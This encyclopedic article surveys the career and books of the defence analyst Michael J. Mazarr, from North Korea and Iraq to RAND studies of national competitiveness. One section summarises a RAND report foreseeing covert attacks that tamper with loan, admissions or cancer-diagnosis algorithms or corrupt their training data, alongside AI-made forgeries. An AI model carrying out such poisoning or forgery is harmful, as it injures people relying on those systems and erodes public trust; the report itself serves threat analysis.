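# Michael J. Mazarr: career, main books and work on AI

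## Education, Congress and CSIS: the career before the National War College

Michael J. Mazarr (born 1965) is an American political scientist who has written on defence policy since the end of the Cold War and on artificial intelligence since about the end of 2023. He works at RAND as a senior political scientist and is also a professor at the RAND School of Public Policy, where his subject is policy analysis. RAND is a nonprofit research institution that does much of its work for the US Defense Department and other public bodies.

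Mazarr began his career at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that researches public policy and publishes advice for governments and the public. He left for about two years to work for a member of Congress, then returned to edit the CSIS journal. He next worked for an electronics industry trade association, then became president of the Henry L. Stimson Center, a nonpartisan think tank on international peace and security. After that he taught at the National War College, the Defense Department school in Washington where senior officers and officials study national security strategy, with a break to serve on the staff of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. He joined RAND in October 2014, according to *Michael J. Mazarr*, his contributor page at the online defence magazine War on the Rocks.

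### Degrees and early posts

Mazarr took two degrees at Georgetown University, a BA in government and an MA in security studies, and earned his doctorate in public policy at the University of Maryland. His published biographies do not give years for the degrees, but he had all three by June 1994, when he was twenty-eight or twenty-nine. The biographical sketch in his *The Revolution in Military Affairs*, from that month, also credited him with writing five books and editing five anthologies.

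He also served seven years in the US Navy Reserve as an intelligence specialist, in both enlisted and commissioned ranks, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI). This service has no published dates either, but the 1994 sketch implies that it had ended by then.

Mazarr spent eleven years at CSIS, in two stretches. During the first, he was a researcher and then a senior fellow in international security studies, and in March 1993 the centre published *The Military Technical Revolution*, a report he directed and mostly wrote. He then went to the House of Representatives as legislative assistant for foreign affairs and chief writer for Dave McCurdy, an Oklahoma Democrat. He held that job for two years, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mike Mazarr*. McCurdy left the House in January 1995, so the job must have run from roughly 1993 until then.

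Back at CSIS, Mazarr edited *The Washington Quarterly*, the centre's journal of international affairs, and later directed the centre's New Millennium Project. Judging by the bookseller Wonder Book's description of *Global Trends 2005*, he was still directing the project when he published the book in June 1999.

McCurdy had meanwhile become president of the Electronic Industries Alliance, a trade association, as Mark A. DeSorbo reported in the trade press. Mazarr joined it as a senior vice president. Biographies variously describe his role as covering strategic planning, business trends and strategy, or business trends and knowledge sharing. Mazarr, a former aide to McCurdy, appears to have followed him there, but this is an inference from their two careers.

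The biographies also give no dates for Mazarr's presidency of the Stimson Center. Michael Krepon, a co-founder, ran the centre until 2000, according to the Stimson Center's *Michael Krepon*. Ellen Laipson had been president for more than thirteen years when the Stimson Center (2015) announced a change of president in September 2015. Mazarr's term therefore fell between 2000 and the autumn of 2002 and lasted less than three years.

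### *North Korea and the Bomb*

The book Mazarr was best known for in the 1990s grew out of his years working in Congress. North Korea had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. International inspectors later found signs that it had separated more plutonium, the explosive material for a bomb, than it admitted, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. President Clinton declared that November that the United States would not let North Korea build a bomb, and by June 1994 his administration was considering sanctions and air strikes. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and opened the way to a deal, the Agreed Framework, which the two governments signed in October.

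In *North Korea and the Bomb*, Mazarr (1995) tells this story using dozens of interviews with officials from the main countries involved. The book opens in early June 1994, as the American journalist and scholar Selig Harrison sets out on his fourth visit to the North. Private visitors like him, some of whom met Kim Il Sung shortly before his death, appear throughout the book alongside the diplomats. Mazarr tries to explain why the North might believe it needed nuclear weapons. He faults the American side for confusion about goals and a refusal to act decisively. He wrote this criticism of a Democratic administration while working for a Democratic congressman, or very soon after.

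Mazarr did not intend his charge of indecision as a call for air strikes. In an autumn 1995 article in *International Security*, summarised at the time in the Wilson Quarterly's *North Korea's Nuclear 'Threat'*, he argued that strictly enforcing nonproliferation would have risked a war in Korea, the failure of the South's young democracy, a collapse of the North followed by a violent and expensive unification, and new friction with Japan, Russia and China. He judged those risks "simply too high".

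He also doubted that a harder line would have worked. China, Russia, Japan and South Korea all feared war or a sudden collapse in the North, and were reluctant to join in sanctions. Air strikes on the nuclear site at Yongbyon had a more basic problem, since nobody in Washington knew where the plutonium that mattered was. It was "small enough to fit inside a football", and the North had dug shelters into hard rock that most precision weapons could not penetrate.

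The two texts are consistent if the confusion lay in the goal itself. Clinton had announced an absolute aim, and his government then found that it valued other interests in the region more. On this reading, nonproliferation is one interest to weigh against others, and a government that declares it absolute will end up retreating in public. That leaves offering incentives for restraint. Under the Agreed Framework, the North froze its nuclear programme and promised to eventually admit inspectors to its nuclear waste sites. In return, it was to get two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, and free fuel oil until they were ready. Critics called this appeasement. Mazarr defended the agreement but warned that Washington and Seoul must not grow so attached to it that they let provocations go unpunished.

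Other analysts disagreed about how much was at stake. The political scientist David Kang thought North Korean bombs would hardly change the military balance, because American troops in the South, backed by American nuclear weapons, already deterred an attack. Henry Sokolski, who ran a nonproliferation group in Washington, thought the danger was blackmail. The North's behaviour after the deal gave his view some support, as it demanded more aid, refused at first to take reactors built in South Korea, and threatened to restart its programme. Estimates of the North's arsenal also varied. A defector said it had five bombs, American intelligence sources said it had one or two crude ones, and Japanese officials doubted it had any.

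Mazarr's case for the Framework has held up better than his hopes for what would follow it. The freeze on plutonium production lasted eight years, until the agreement broke down in 2002, and air strikes could not have guaranteed any freeze. But he also defended the deal as a route to "some sort of a softer landing" for a regime that many then expected to fall. The regime survived and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

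Who was to blame for North Korea's bomb is still in dispute. *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026), an analysis on 38 North, a website about North Korean affairs, describes American policy failure as the standard explanation and cites recent work by Victor Cha and Joel Wit as examples. Mazarr's book gave an early version of that explanation. Nicholas Miller and Vipin Narang, also cited in the article, suggest that North Korea is an outlier that the usual theories of proliferation do not explain. If they are right, it is a poor case from which to draw general rules, as Mazarr wanted to do in a book he subtitled *A Case Study in Nonproliferation*.

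### Virtual nuclear arsenals

In the same year, he turned to the states that already had nuclear weapons. *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (Mazarr, 1995), an article in the journal *Survival*, discussed an option between keeping these weapons and abolishing them. A state with a virtual arsenal keeps the components, the nuclear material and the people who can put them together, but no assembled weapons. It deters enemies by its ability to rebuild. Because no weapon is assembled, nobody can launch one by accident or in a panic.

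One objection is that a government that secretly kept twenty finished bombs would have an enormous advantage over rivals that had dismantled theirs. In a crisis, each side would also have reason to start reassembling before the other did, and that race might itself cause a war. Stored parts would be a tempting target too. Mazarr had specialists examine these problems in a volume he edited in 1997. BookCurl's listing for *Nuclear Weapons in a Transformed World* shows chapters by David Kay on verification, Bruce Blair on command and warning, and Michael Wheeler on reassembly, followed by studies of Russia, China, France and Britain. Kenneth Waltz also contributed a chapter, *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (Waltz, 1997). He was an obvious choice because he was the best-known defender of the view that nuclear weapons keep the peace, though that view also made him unlikely to be persuaded.

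No nuclear power adopted the scheme, though some academics continued to discuss it. Times Higher Education's *Disarming thoughts on power* reports that the British scholar John Baylis counted it among the abolitionist ideas worth exploring even at some risk.

### War and society in an age of information

Much of Mazarr's other work in the decade concerned conventional forces. He wrote a book on light infantry, another on the 1991 Gulf War with Don Snider and James Blackwell, and then the 1993 report, which the Pentagon's acquisition office paid for. Over six months, he and five other senior analysts at CSIS met with more than 75 outside experts to work out which new technologies, doctrines and types of force would have a revolutionary effect on American military power up to about 2010, and which would have only a marginal one. Mazarr dismissed the argument over whether to call the change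 a revolution as "largely semantic".

A year later Mazarr was readier to use the word "revolution". In April 1994 he presented *The Revolution in Military Affairs* at an Army War College conference, with help from the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that makes long-range comparisons of the United States and its rivals. The same office commissioned his study of national competitiveness almost three decades later. Mazarr argues in the 1994 paper that no such revolution is purely military, because new weapons and new kinds of army grow out of wider social and political change. He saw that change at the time as the rise of a decentralised, "information-based" society.

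He drew four principles for defence planning from this. Information dominance means having the facts about the battle and keeping them from the enemy; in the Gulf War, intelligence sometimes took 48 hours to reach the units that needed it. Synergy is close cooperation among the services. Disengaged combat means fighting from beyond the reach of the enemy's weapons, as American tanks did in the Gulf when they destroyed Iraqi tanks from 3,000 yards or more. Civilianization is a blurring of the line between the military and civilian worlds.

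Mazarr was more cautious about this than many who wrote on the subject at the time. He warned that troops could be overwhelmed by information, that hackers might disable the computers everything depended on, and that a rigid, automated chain of command would get "a nasty shock" in a real war. He admitted that disengaged combat had little to offer against guerrillas. He also sharply criticized the Pentagon's planning. Its recent Bottom-Up Review had proposed fighting a regional war with four to five Army divisions, ten fighter wings and four to five aircraft carriers, almost exactly the force the United States had sent against Iraq in 1991.

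The monograph's oddest feature is a long passage on chaos theory, the mathematics of systems in which starting differences too small to measure lead to completely different results. Mazarr argues that world politics is such a system, so attempts to predict the behaviour of states or the future of war are bound to fail. "Anything, quite simply, is possible," he writes, and he concludes that planners should build forces for every level of conflict and stop guessing at the enemy.

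Five years later, Mazarr (1999) published a forecast, *Global Trends 2005*. It described a shift from an industrial economy to one based on knowledge, which the publisher's summary ranks with the move from hunting and gathering to farming. The forecast contradicts the 1994 monograph less than it seems to. Mazarr had said in the monograph that even chaotic systems have tendencies, and the book includes a section on chaos and complexity. It offers six trends and six scenarios instead of predicting a single future.

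Mazarr specialised in the design of armed forces, but *Global Trends 2005* gives a great deal of attention to the inner condition of societies. It describes six trends. The first two cover foundations, such as culture and the gap between rich and poor worlds, and the "engines of history", which are scientific, technological, social and psychological. The third is an economy that runs on human skill, with work reorganised to match. The fourth is the growth of globalisation and tribalism together. In the fifth, hierarchical authorities decline, which brings social instability and a political crisis before new authorities replace them. In the sixth, people find the pace of life, and the media that fill it, hard to bear, and become alienated and pessimistic.

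The scenarios for 2005 include a liberal "End of History", a concert of powers, a new medievalism, ecological catastrophe, a depression that produces demagogues, and a return of the great powers. None of them had clearly happened by 2005. The return of the great powers came closest some years later, and great-power rivalry became the main subject of Mazarr's work at RAND.

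## The National War College and the books on Islamism, risk and Iraq

Mazarr was professor of national security strategy at the National War College until he left for RAND in 2014, and he also became associate dean for academics there. His biographies don't give a start date for either post. The deanship probably came later, because a Small Wars Journal biography from his time at the college lists only the professorship, while an FPRI biography written after January 2010 lists both.

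The college's course lasts ten months, and its students are mostly in their early forties. The commandant described the teaching to Congress in June 2009 in *Statement of Major General Robert P. Steel* (Steel, 2009). Each seminar had thirteen students, drawn from the armed services, the State Department and other agencies, and including two foreign officers. They began with historical cases and methods of analysis, then studied military force, other tools of statecraft, domestic politics and the wider world. Near the end they wrote their own strategies and spent about two weeks studying a region abroad. The college's two associate deans both taught and helped design courses. One oversaw faculty and ran the searches for military instructors. Mazarr's post, as the title implies, concerned the academic programme.

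Mazarr was away when Steel testified. From December 2008 to January 2010, he was special assistant to Admiral Mike Mullen, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, serving through the last weeks of the Bush administration and the first year of Obama's. He must have begun work on his Iraq book, *Leap of Faith*, at about the time he returned, since it came out in March 2019 and his publisher says it draws on nine years of research.

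### *Unmodern Men in the Modern World*

Six years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Mazarr thought the US government still did not understand its enemy. In *Unmodern Men in the Modern World* (2007), he goes through President George W. Bush's speeches and the official strategy papers and finds that they consistently portray the enemy as evildoers who hate freedom. In October 2005 Bush denied that the enemy had any grievances that anyone could address. Mazarr objects that if this were true, the only option left would be to annihilate them. He calls the jihadists' tactics abhorrent and asks for no sympathy, but he wants to know what drives them.

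Mazarr argues that radical Islamism is the latest in a series of violent revolts against modernity. In his account, modernisation unsettles every society it reaches, and some societies produce movements that want to restore old national values by force. These societies have typically made a promising start but suffer from corrupt government and foreign meddling. He opens his case with quotations by and about angry intellectuals, whom he identifies only afterwards as Japanese nationalists of the early 1930s, forerunners of Nazism, the Russian intelligentsia before the revolution, and two Islamist thinkers, the Iranian Jalal Al-e Ahmad and the Egyptian Sayyid Qutb. He also cites the psychiatrist Marc Sageman, who found that terrorists had typically been socially and spiritually alienated just before they joined.

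The Russians fit the comparison badly, because in the passages Mazarr quotes they have faith in reason and science and see themselves as bearers of a Western message. The Japanese and German writers felt nearly the opposite. The Russians shared the others' isolation and sense of mission, but people can bring those to almost any cause. The parallels better support the narrower claim, which Mazarr takes from the dockworker and writer Eric Hoffer, that fanatical movements attract the same kinds of people whatever they preach.

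### *Rethinking Risk in National Security*

Before he joined RAND, Mazarr also studied the financial crisis of 2007–08 as a fellow of the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank. Financial firms had arguably the most elaborate risk models in existence, yet leading ones took on enough risk to destroy themselves, often without knowing it. In *Rethinking Risk in National Security* (Mazarr, 2016), he asks what defence planners, who were relying more and more on their own risk assessments, should learn from these failures.

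One problem was that they did not agree on what "risk" meant. *Rethinking Risk in Defense* (Mazarr, 2015), which sets out much of the argument, lists half a dozen meanings in use, including threats and the gap between a strategy's ends and its means. A standard definition multiplies the probability of a bad event by its consequences. That works for an insurer with thousands of similar cases but, as he explains in *Fixes for Risk Assessment in Defense* (Mazarr, 2015), not for a decision such as whether to invade Syria, because each such case is unique and people's choices keep changing the outcome. He had used chaos theory to make a similar point about world politics in his 1994 monograph.

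False precision is then worse than no number. A bank's risk officer might report a 5 per cent chance of losing more than a quarter of the firm's capital in a year without telling the directors that the figure depends on guesses about subprime mortgages. Similarly, a general who reads that a plan carries "moderate risk" doesn't see the guesses behind that rating and has an excuse to stop thinking about the risk.

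Mazarr proposes that defence officials use "risk" to mean what could go wrong as they carry out a strategy. A presidential directive would require an assessment of these risks before every major national security decision. The assessment would cover how other countries might react, possible indirect effects and the consequences of failure, and its purpose would be to make leaders argue. Because leaders will still miss things, he also wants armed forces that can absorb surprises, with a wide range of capabilities and none whose loss would disable the rest.

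His diagnosis partly undercuts the case for a compulsory assessment, because he found that even the most elaborate procedures could not cure skewed incentives, cognitive biases and groupthink. He therefore puts much of his hope in organisational culture, with leaders who value the people who bring them warnings and punish those who ignore risk. This approach depends on the leaders, who in the case of Iraq would not listen.

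### *Leap of Faith*

*Leap of Faith* (Mazarr, 2019) is about how the United States came to invade Iraq in March 2003. The people who made that decision still disagree about how they reached it. Mazarr interviewed more than a hundred participants, whom he does not name, and read hundreds of declassified American and British documents and records of the interrogations of Saddam Hussein and other Iraqi leaders. Forney (2022), an Army strategist who reviewed the book in Joint Force Quarterly, thought no other work on the decision had a deeper store of personal recollections. Documents were harder to get, and in a podcast interview published as The China Project's *Déjà vu to 2002?* (2022), Mazarr complained that the government had released too little and called the freedom-of-information system a disaster.

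Mazarr's account in *Leap of Faith* starts well before 2001. In 1989 the United States was still seeking better relations with Saddam. He then invaded Kuwait, and a decade of disputes over weapons followed. By the late 1990s many officials in the Clinton administration had concluded that American policy in the region could not be secure while he ruled, though nobody proposed an invasion at that stage. Mazarr calls such convictions "evolved collective beliefs". Officials stop questioning them and fall back on them when a choice is too uncertain to calculate. Bush's advisers inherited the belief that somebody had to deal with Saddam, and they debated how to do it for eight months without settling the question.

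The September 11 attacks made Iraq an urgent matter. An aide to Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was writing notes about Saddam that afternoon. Within days the administration had chosen a global war on terrorism over a campaign confined to the attackers in Afghanistan, and a Pentagon paper for a meeting at Camp David treated Afghanistan and Iraq together. Bush held back at first, but in November he told Rumsfeld to work on the Iraq war plans again. Mazarr thinks some key officials had come to regard the decision to go to war as made by the end of 2001.

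Bush and his senior officials never met to decide whether to invade Iraq. In the middle of 2002 Richard Haass, head of policy planning at the State Department, asked the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, for a proper debate on whether to invade. She told him the decision had been made. In August Colin Powell, the secretary of state, went over the risks with Bush but did not oppose the war. Late that year Bush asked Rice and Powell whether they supported him. Bush himself dates the decision to March 2003, when he gave the order. Mazarr argues that each official acted as though somebody else had already decided, an explanation that is odder and more convincing than a secret plot or a formal choice.

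Nobody had worked out how to govern Iraq, and Rumsfeld expected American troops to leave within months. In *Dissecting Strategic Decision Making*, a review for The Strategy Bridge, the former Pentagon official Frank Hoffman writes that Mazarr is particularly hard on General Tommy Franks, the regional commander, for telling Bush he had a plan for the period after the fighting. Paul Bremer arrived in May 2003 to run the occupation and intended to stay, which shocked Rumsfeld.

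Mazarr attributes all this to an old American belief in a right and duty to improve the world, combined with a desperate feeling after September 11 that the country had to act. He calls the belief missionary or messianic and holds that it alone would not have produced the war.

The National's *Michael Mazarr's careful, intelligent new book* quotes him dismissing as "stubborn and erroneous mythologies" the ideas that neoconservatives conspired to bring about the Iraq war, that Vice President Dick Cheney controlled Bush, and that the war was for oil, Israel or Halliburton, the oil services company Cheney had run. Mazarr found no such motives in the interviews or the documents. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since people rarely confess to such things, but the war's broad support also counts against a plot. Most large American newspapers supported it, and many Democrats voted for it.

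In Mazarr's account, officials could sincerely believe Iraq was dangerous and still mislead the public about the evidence. He argues that senior officials repeated false claims about weapons of mass destruction because they believed them, after years of intelligence reports that seemed solid. He had been less willing to credit the administration's sincerity in 2007, when he accused it of describing the enemy in whatever way suited its purposes. Yet he also writes that Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003 contained claims that intelligence officials knew to be false, and he thinks Cheney went far beyond the evidence on Iraq's nuclear programme.

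He also does not attribute the war to faulty intelligence. The agencies were wrong about the weapons, but they rejected the supposed alliance between Saddam and al-Qaeda, and officials still believed in it. When the CIA presented its case on the weapons, Bush asked whether that was all it had. George Tenet, the agency's director, called the case a "slam dunk", and that settled the matter. Better intelligence on weapons would also not have given anyone a plan for running Iraq.

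Mazarr still wants to hold the officials accountable, and he borrows a standard from the law. A carmaker that sells cars knowing the brakes will fail is negligent even if it means no harm. By the same reasoning, leaders commit "policy negligence" when they fail to question their information, consult several sources or take risks seriously, or when they suppress debate. Hoffman reads the book as holding Bush most accountable, both for the decision and for the climate in which his officials worked. Forney thinks the main blame falls on Rumsfeld and Cheney. To prevent a repeat, Mazarr proposes a permanent commission of independent strategists who would give presidents blunt advice beforehand and publish verdicts afterwards. Hoffman, who otherwise liked the book very much, found this remedy limited. He may not have been a detached reader, as Mazarr's FPRI biography lists him as a member of a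 strategy study group.

### Two hostile reviews

Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army officer, thought Mazarr was too lenient with the officials. In his New York Times review, *Why Did We Fight the Iraq War?* (Bacevich, 2019), he calls the invasion "more like a crime" than a tragedy. He argues that great powers seldom act out of altruism and that the missionary explanation is an evasion. In his view, frightened and angry men attacked Iraq to avoid facing the fact that decades of bad American policy in the Middle East had led to September 11.

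Much of this is already in Mazarr's account. He describes panic and a wish to show the world that nobody should mess with the United States, and the targets in Afghanistan seemed too small for that purpose. Bacevich takes most of his evidence that the administration was out of control from the book he is reviewing. He offers less evidence for his own theory that officials wanted to avoid a reckoning with past policy. The theory could be true, but he infers it from the policy's failure and cites nothing that shows officials thinking that way.

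Bacevich's comparison with a drunk driver also weakens his own argument, because courts convict drunk drivers who meant no harm, which is Mazarr's point about negligence. But Bacevich is right that Mazarr's negligence standard has a gap. He considers the war a patently illegal attack on a country that had not attacked the United States. A president who consulted everyone, planned the occupation carefully and then launched the same invasion would pass most of Mazarr's tests.

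Mazarr also relies heavily on the memories of people with reputations to protect, and because he cannot name them, readers cannot check how far each had an interest in seeming well-meaning. Bacevich does not press this problem. A reviewer in War on the Rocks faulted a later book on the war, by the historian Melvyn Leffler, for putting too much faith in its sources. Leffler, like Mazarr, rejects the explanations based on oil, a neoconservative cabal and outright lies.

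Lawrence Freedman, who had sat on the official British inquiry into the war, raised a different complaint in *Forgetting Allies* (2019). He found the British missing from Mazarr's account of a campaign in which they supplied, by one pre-war estimate, about 30 per cent of the tanks. He also found that Mazarr had misread a British memo of December 2001 as a scheme for tricking Western publics into war. It was a message from Prime Minister Tony Blair to Bush, trying to stop him from rushing into immediate action. Mazarr also says the Security Council agreed "quickly" to a resolution that took six weeks of hard negotiation. Freedman leaves it to others to assess the account of decisions in Washington, and his corrections do little damage to it. But they show that Mazarr's use of British documents should be treated with caution, and the mistake about the memo is awkward because Mazarr rejects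 the idea that leaders set out to deceive.

### Why warnings go unheeded

In his 2015 article on risk, published four years before his book on Iraq, Mazarr listed the financial crisis with the collapse of Enron, the Bay of Pigs and the chaos in Iraq after the invasion. He wrote that decision-makers in such cases often "simply refused to take seriously the potential consequences" of their plans.

They refused for different reasons. The bankers had models that reassured them, incentives to keep going, and investments so obscure that few people could see the danger. Bush's officials had no reassuring figures and did not ask for any. Mazarr describes their thinking as "value rationality", the sociologist Max Weber's term for following a principle because it is right, whatever the consequences. To someone who believes that the country must remove Saddam, a list of risks is irrelevant, and a colleague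 who raises them seems weak or slow. Mazarr's interviewees repeatedly recalled doubters being told "you just don't get it".

Ignorance was therefore not the main problem. Cheney had once explained in a television interview why marching on Baghdad in 1991 would have been a mistake, naming most of the troubles that followed the 2003 invasion. The National's reviewer criticizes Mazarr for playing down how easy the failure was to predict. If so, Mazarr weakens his own argument, because a more predictable failure would strengthen the charge of negligence.

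The same history gives reason to doubt his remedies. Bacevich points out that the many studies, briefings and planning sessions in the months before the invasion made no difference. A compulsory risk assessment might have made none either. The commission has a better chance of working, since its members would owe nothing to the administration and could embarrass it in public, but it too could only advise a president.

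In *Yes, the U.S. Could Be Drawn Into Yet Another Big War* (Mazarr, 2019), Mazarr warned that Americans still went from being reluctant to fight to feeling they had to act, with little deliberation. By December 2022 he saw some of the same signs in Washington's debate about China. But he acknowledged that there had been no equivalent of September 11, he thought the Biden administration did debate its choices, and he did not expect the United States simply to choose war. He feared that leaders would come to treat the defence of Taiwan as a moral duty, without weighing the consequences, and take steps in peacetime that made a war more likely.

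He also regretted writing so little about Congress and the press. He said that before the war began, a professional journalist could have unearthed perhaps 70 per cent of what he later found, including the planning meetings that people left expecting a disaster.

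## RAND from 2014: deterrence, disinformation and what makes nations competitive

Mazarr moved to RAND in October 2014. In a Niskanen Center podcast interview, *Michael Mazarr on American decline and possible revival* (2022), he described RAND as halfway inside the government. He explained that its researchers see classified information and current plans but are free to tell their sponsors things the sponsors would rather not hear. He became a senior political scientist and, according to the national security news site The Cipher Brief, an associate director of the Strategy, Doctrine, and Resources Program at the Arroyo Center, RAND's research centre for the Army. His current RAND biography omits the associate directorship and adds his professorship at the RAND School of Public Policy.

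In *Understanding Deterrence*, a short RAND paper from 2018, Mazarr argued that deterring an attack means shaping how a potential aggressor thinks, so a government has to begin with what that aggressor wants and fears. He had taken the same approach to North Korea in 1995, when he asked why it might believe it needed a bomb. In *Understanding a New Era of Strategic Competition*, Mazarr, Frederick and Crane (2022) examined the United States' wider rivalry with China and Russia. They concluded that the three powers are mainly contesting the rules, norms and institutions of the international system. They thought the United States was still in a strong position, and that keeping it would depend on economic and technological strength, allies and military posture.

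### *The Emerging Risk of Virtual Societal Warfare*

After Russia tried to influence the 2016 American election, the Office of Net Assessment sponsored research by Mazarr and his colleagues on "hostile social manipulation", by which they mean the deliberate, systematic spread of information to harm another country by changing what its people believe and do. Their RAND report, *Hostile Social Manipulation by Russia and China* (2019), found that the effects of the two countries' campaigns had so far been fairly marginal and that some campaigns had backfired. It also found that campaigns could exploit a society's divisions but seldom create them, and that Moscow and Beijing may have had less of a strategy than people assumed.

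In *The Emerging Risk of Virtual Societal Warfare* (2019), Mazarr, Bauer and colleagues looked five to ten years ahead and expected a third kind of attack, in addition to propaganda, which works on beliefs, and conventional cyberattacks, which use a network to reach something physical, such as a power station. The new attacks would target the databases, algorithms and connected devices that a modern society uses to run its daily life. They use the term "virtual societal warfare" for a gradual, persistent campaign that combines this kind of tampering with propaganda and forgery.

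Such an attack would work best if nobody noticed it. An attacker might break into a bank's loan approval program or a university's admissions program and alter it slightly, so that the results seemed random and unfair but showed no obvious sign of tampering. Programs that learn from data are good targets because even their makers often cannot explain their decisions. The attacker could also corrupt their training data. Victims would blame the bank, the university or the flaws of a complicated system. In a deadlier version, the attacker changes the algorithm that thousands of hospitals use to diagnose cancer. Some patients might die early, and many more people would stop trusting hospitals.

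Mazarr and colleagues thought this loss of trust would often be the real aim. They borrowed the sociologist Anthony Giddens's point that people in technological societies already have to rely on systems they neither understand nor control. An attacker also runs less risk by causing a run of odd loan refusals than by causing a national blackout, because the target country is likely to retaliate for a blackout but may not realize that the refusals are an attack.

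The authors expected AI to make these campaigns cheap. They foresaw programs that would fill social media with thousands of messages, recordings and videos, and chatbots that could pass for human and argue with people. Forgers already had generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes images and a second tries to spot the fakes, which trains the first to make better ones. The company Lyrebird could adapt its software to a new voice using a one-minute recording. One analyst they cite had predicted in 2017 that fake audio would fool an untrained ear within a year or two, and some forensic tests within five to ten. A politician caught on a genuine recording could then dismiss it as a fake. But they also warned against exaggerating how fast AI would advance over the next decade.

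They wrote three scenarios to show where this might lead, and stressed that neither the events nor the dates were predictions. In "The Death of Reality", set in 2025, Facebook has bought the *New York Times* and uses an algorithm to pick the stories each reader is likely to want. Somebody, probably a foreign government, has released forged memos, recordings and video purporting to show that the U.S. government staged the September 11 attacks. Websites expose the forgeries immediately, but a third of Americans believe the forged evidence or have serious questions. The other two scenarios describe a public split into closed communities of belief and a society that leaves its decisions to algorithms.

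This 2019 forecast was more accurate about the technology than about its effects, though it was sometimes too cautious about what the technology would do. The authors thought that software might produce realistic video of people from a typed description in ten to fifteen years, but companies were selling such tools within about six. AI-aided influence campaigns are common in 2026, but their results have been uneven, closer to the modest findings of the companion report than to the death of reality. Quieter attacks on loan or hiring programs are harder to assess because a successful one would look like an ordinary malfunction.

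### *The Societal Foundations of National Competitiveness*

James Baker, the director of the Office of Net Assessment, wanted to know what makes a society strong and how this bore on the rivalry with China. He was a retired Air Force officer who, like Mazarr, had worked for Admiral Mullen. Mazarr told the Niskanen Center's podcast that officials tended to think about the rivalry in terms of weapons, budgets and key technologies. Baker suspected that economic growth and technical progress came from something more basic in a society, and he wanted to lay the groundwork for comparing whole societies.

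Mazarr completed the resulting 419-page report, *The Societal Foundations of National Competitiveness*, in January 2022. He illustrates its argument with the Cold War, which he thinks the United States won because it was the more energetic, inventive and legitimate society. Mazarr wrote the text, with background research from about six RAND colleagues and contributions from about eight outside historians.

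The study took 15 months and had three stages. The team first read comparative histories of why nations rise and fall, and listed every cause they proposed. Some authors favoured a single cause, as Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson did with institutions, while others, such as Deirdre McCloskey, stressed ideas and values. The team then examined 12 historical cases, from ancient Rome to the present United States, to see whether each factor was present and what effect it had. Finally, they looked for modern research supporting or contradicting the remaining factors, such as studies of whether inequality slows growth.

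*The Sources of Societal Competitiveness* (Mazarr, 2022), a summary of the study, sets out the seven characteristics that the team kept. One is national ambition and will, a drive to achieve and lead and a belief that the nation has a destiny. The team found no country or empire that rose to global predominance and stayed dynamic for long without some form of it. Another is a unified national identity, which helped Britain, the United States and Meiji Japan, which modernised rapidly after 1868. The Ottoman and Austro-Hungarian empires and the Soviet Union suffered from fractured identities.

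Shared opportunity means that people can use their talents whatever their family, class, gender or race. The most successful societies also recruit talented people from abroad. Mazarr could draw on plenty of modern research here, but some of the numbers are hard to believe. He cites an estimate that greater social mobility could improve economic growth by 2 to 4 per cent a year. If that means percentage points, it would at least roughly double the usual American growth rate.

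Mazarr thinks an active state should create the conditions for success without trying to run the economy, since he considers state control counterproductive everywhere. He gave examples in *Seven Ways Nations Attain and Keep National Competitiveness* (2022), a podcast from the technology policy think tank ITIF. Industrial Britain used trade policy, supported research to some extent and kept developing the law around business, and the Victorians later limited what industry could do. Postwar Japan supported whole industries and then left the companies to compete. Mazarr rejects the choice between market and state, and thinks the best results have come from an open market with a government that intervenes at its edges.

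Effective institutions, public and private, make it cheaper to do business and fill gaps that the state leaves. A learning and adapting society looks for new ideas and puts them to use. The Meiji government, by Mazarr's account, sent almost half of its senior officials abroad for about eighteen months to bring back lessons. He regards this characteristic as central to the other six. The last characteristic, competitive diversity and pluralism, covers variety among a country's people and overlapping authorities that compete with one another. His example is American states, which try different policies on homelessness or medical care and copy the ones that work.

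### Balance, synergy and the elite

These qualities can be harmful in excess. Ambition can turn into overreach, which Mazarr counts among the most common causes of imperial decline, and a strong shared identity can become an orthodoxy that nobody dares to question. He saw the second danger in the American armed forces, which he told the Niskanen Center had great difficulty giving up the belief that they were winning in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. He had found a similar orthodoxy among the officials who planned the invasion of Iraq, though theirs came before the war.

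The seven characteristics also reinforce each other, and Mazarr attributes the greatest advantage to this synergy. Good institutions protect opportunity, opportunity brings talented people forward, and an active state needs efficient institutions to get anything done. The most successful modern societies combine the characteristics in a similar way, which he calls the "Renaissance spirit". They are open, curious and tolerant, and confident enough to take ideas from outsiders. Decline also reinforces itself. When people lose faith in institutions, they turn to extreme politics, the parties stop cooperating, and the institutions get worse.

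Mazarr thinks a nation gains enormously when its elite is capable and serves the public, and that it decays when the elite use their positions to enrich themselves or to favour their own family or group. He also lists influences outside the seven, including geography, population, natural disasters, sound finances and a country's place in trade networks.

### The verdict on the United States

About a tenth of the work went into applying the list to the United States. Mazarr found signs of stagnation in all seven characteristics and marked four as most at risk:

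- **National ambition and will:** polls suggest that Americans are losing faith in the national project.
- **Unified national identity:** polarisation and fragmentation are growing.
- **Shared opportunity:** social mobility has slowed since the middle of the twentieth century, and inequality is rising.
- **A learning and adapting society:** the country still does well by world standards but has stopped improving on many measures, and false information is a major threat.

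He was less worried about the other three. The government still invests heavily in some fields, such as research, though bureaucracy and party conflict often paralyse it. American institutions still rank well internationally but are losing legitimacy, and diversity and pluralism have held up. In the ITIF interview he said national identity concerned him most, because a divided Congress cannot repair the other weaknesses. He admitted that historical comparison is difficult, since the country was also divided in 1860.

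Mazarr thought the United States could avoid decline. It has far more accumulated wealth than China, and he believed good policy could ease most American problems, whereas China has to deal with its debts, property bubble and ageing population through a centralised and more corrupt system. He was less sure what would make Americans act. Speaking to the Niskanen Center, he cited the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that only catastrophes such as world wars or plagues had stopped elites in large declining societies from capturing more and more of the wealth.

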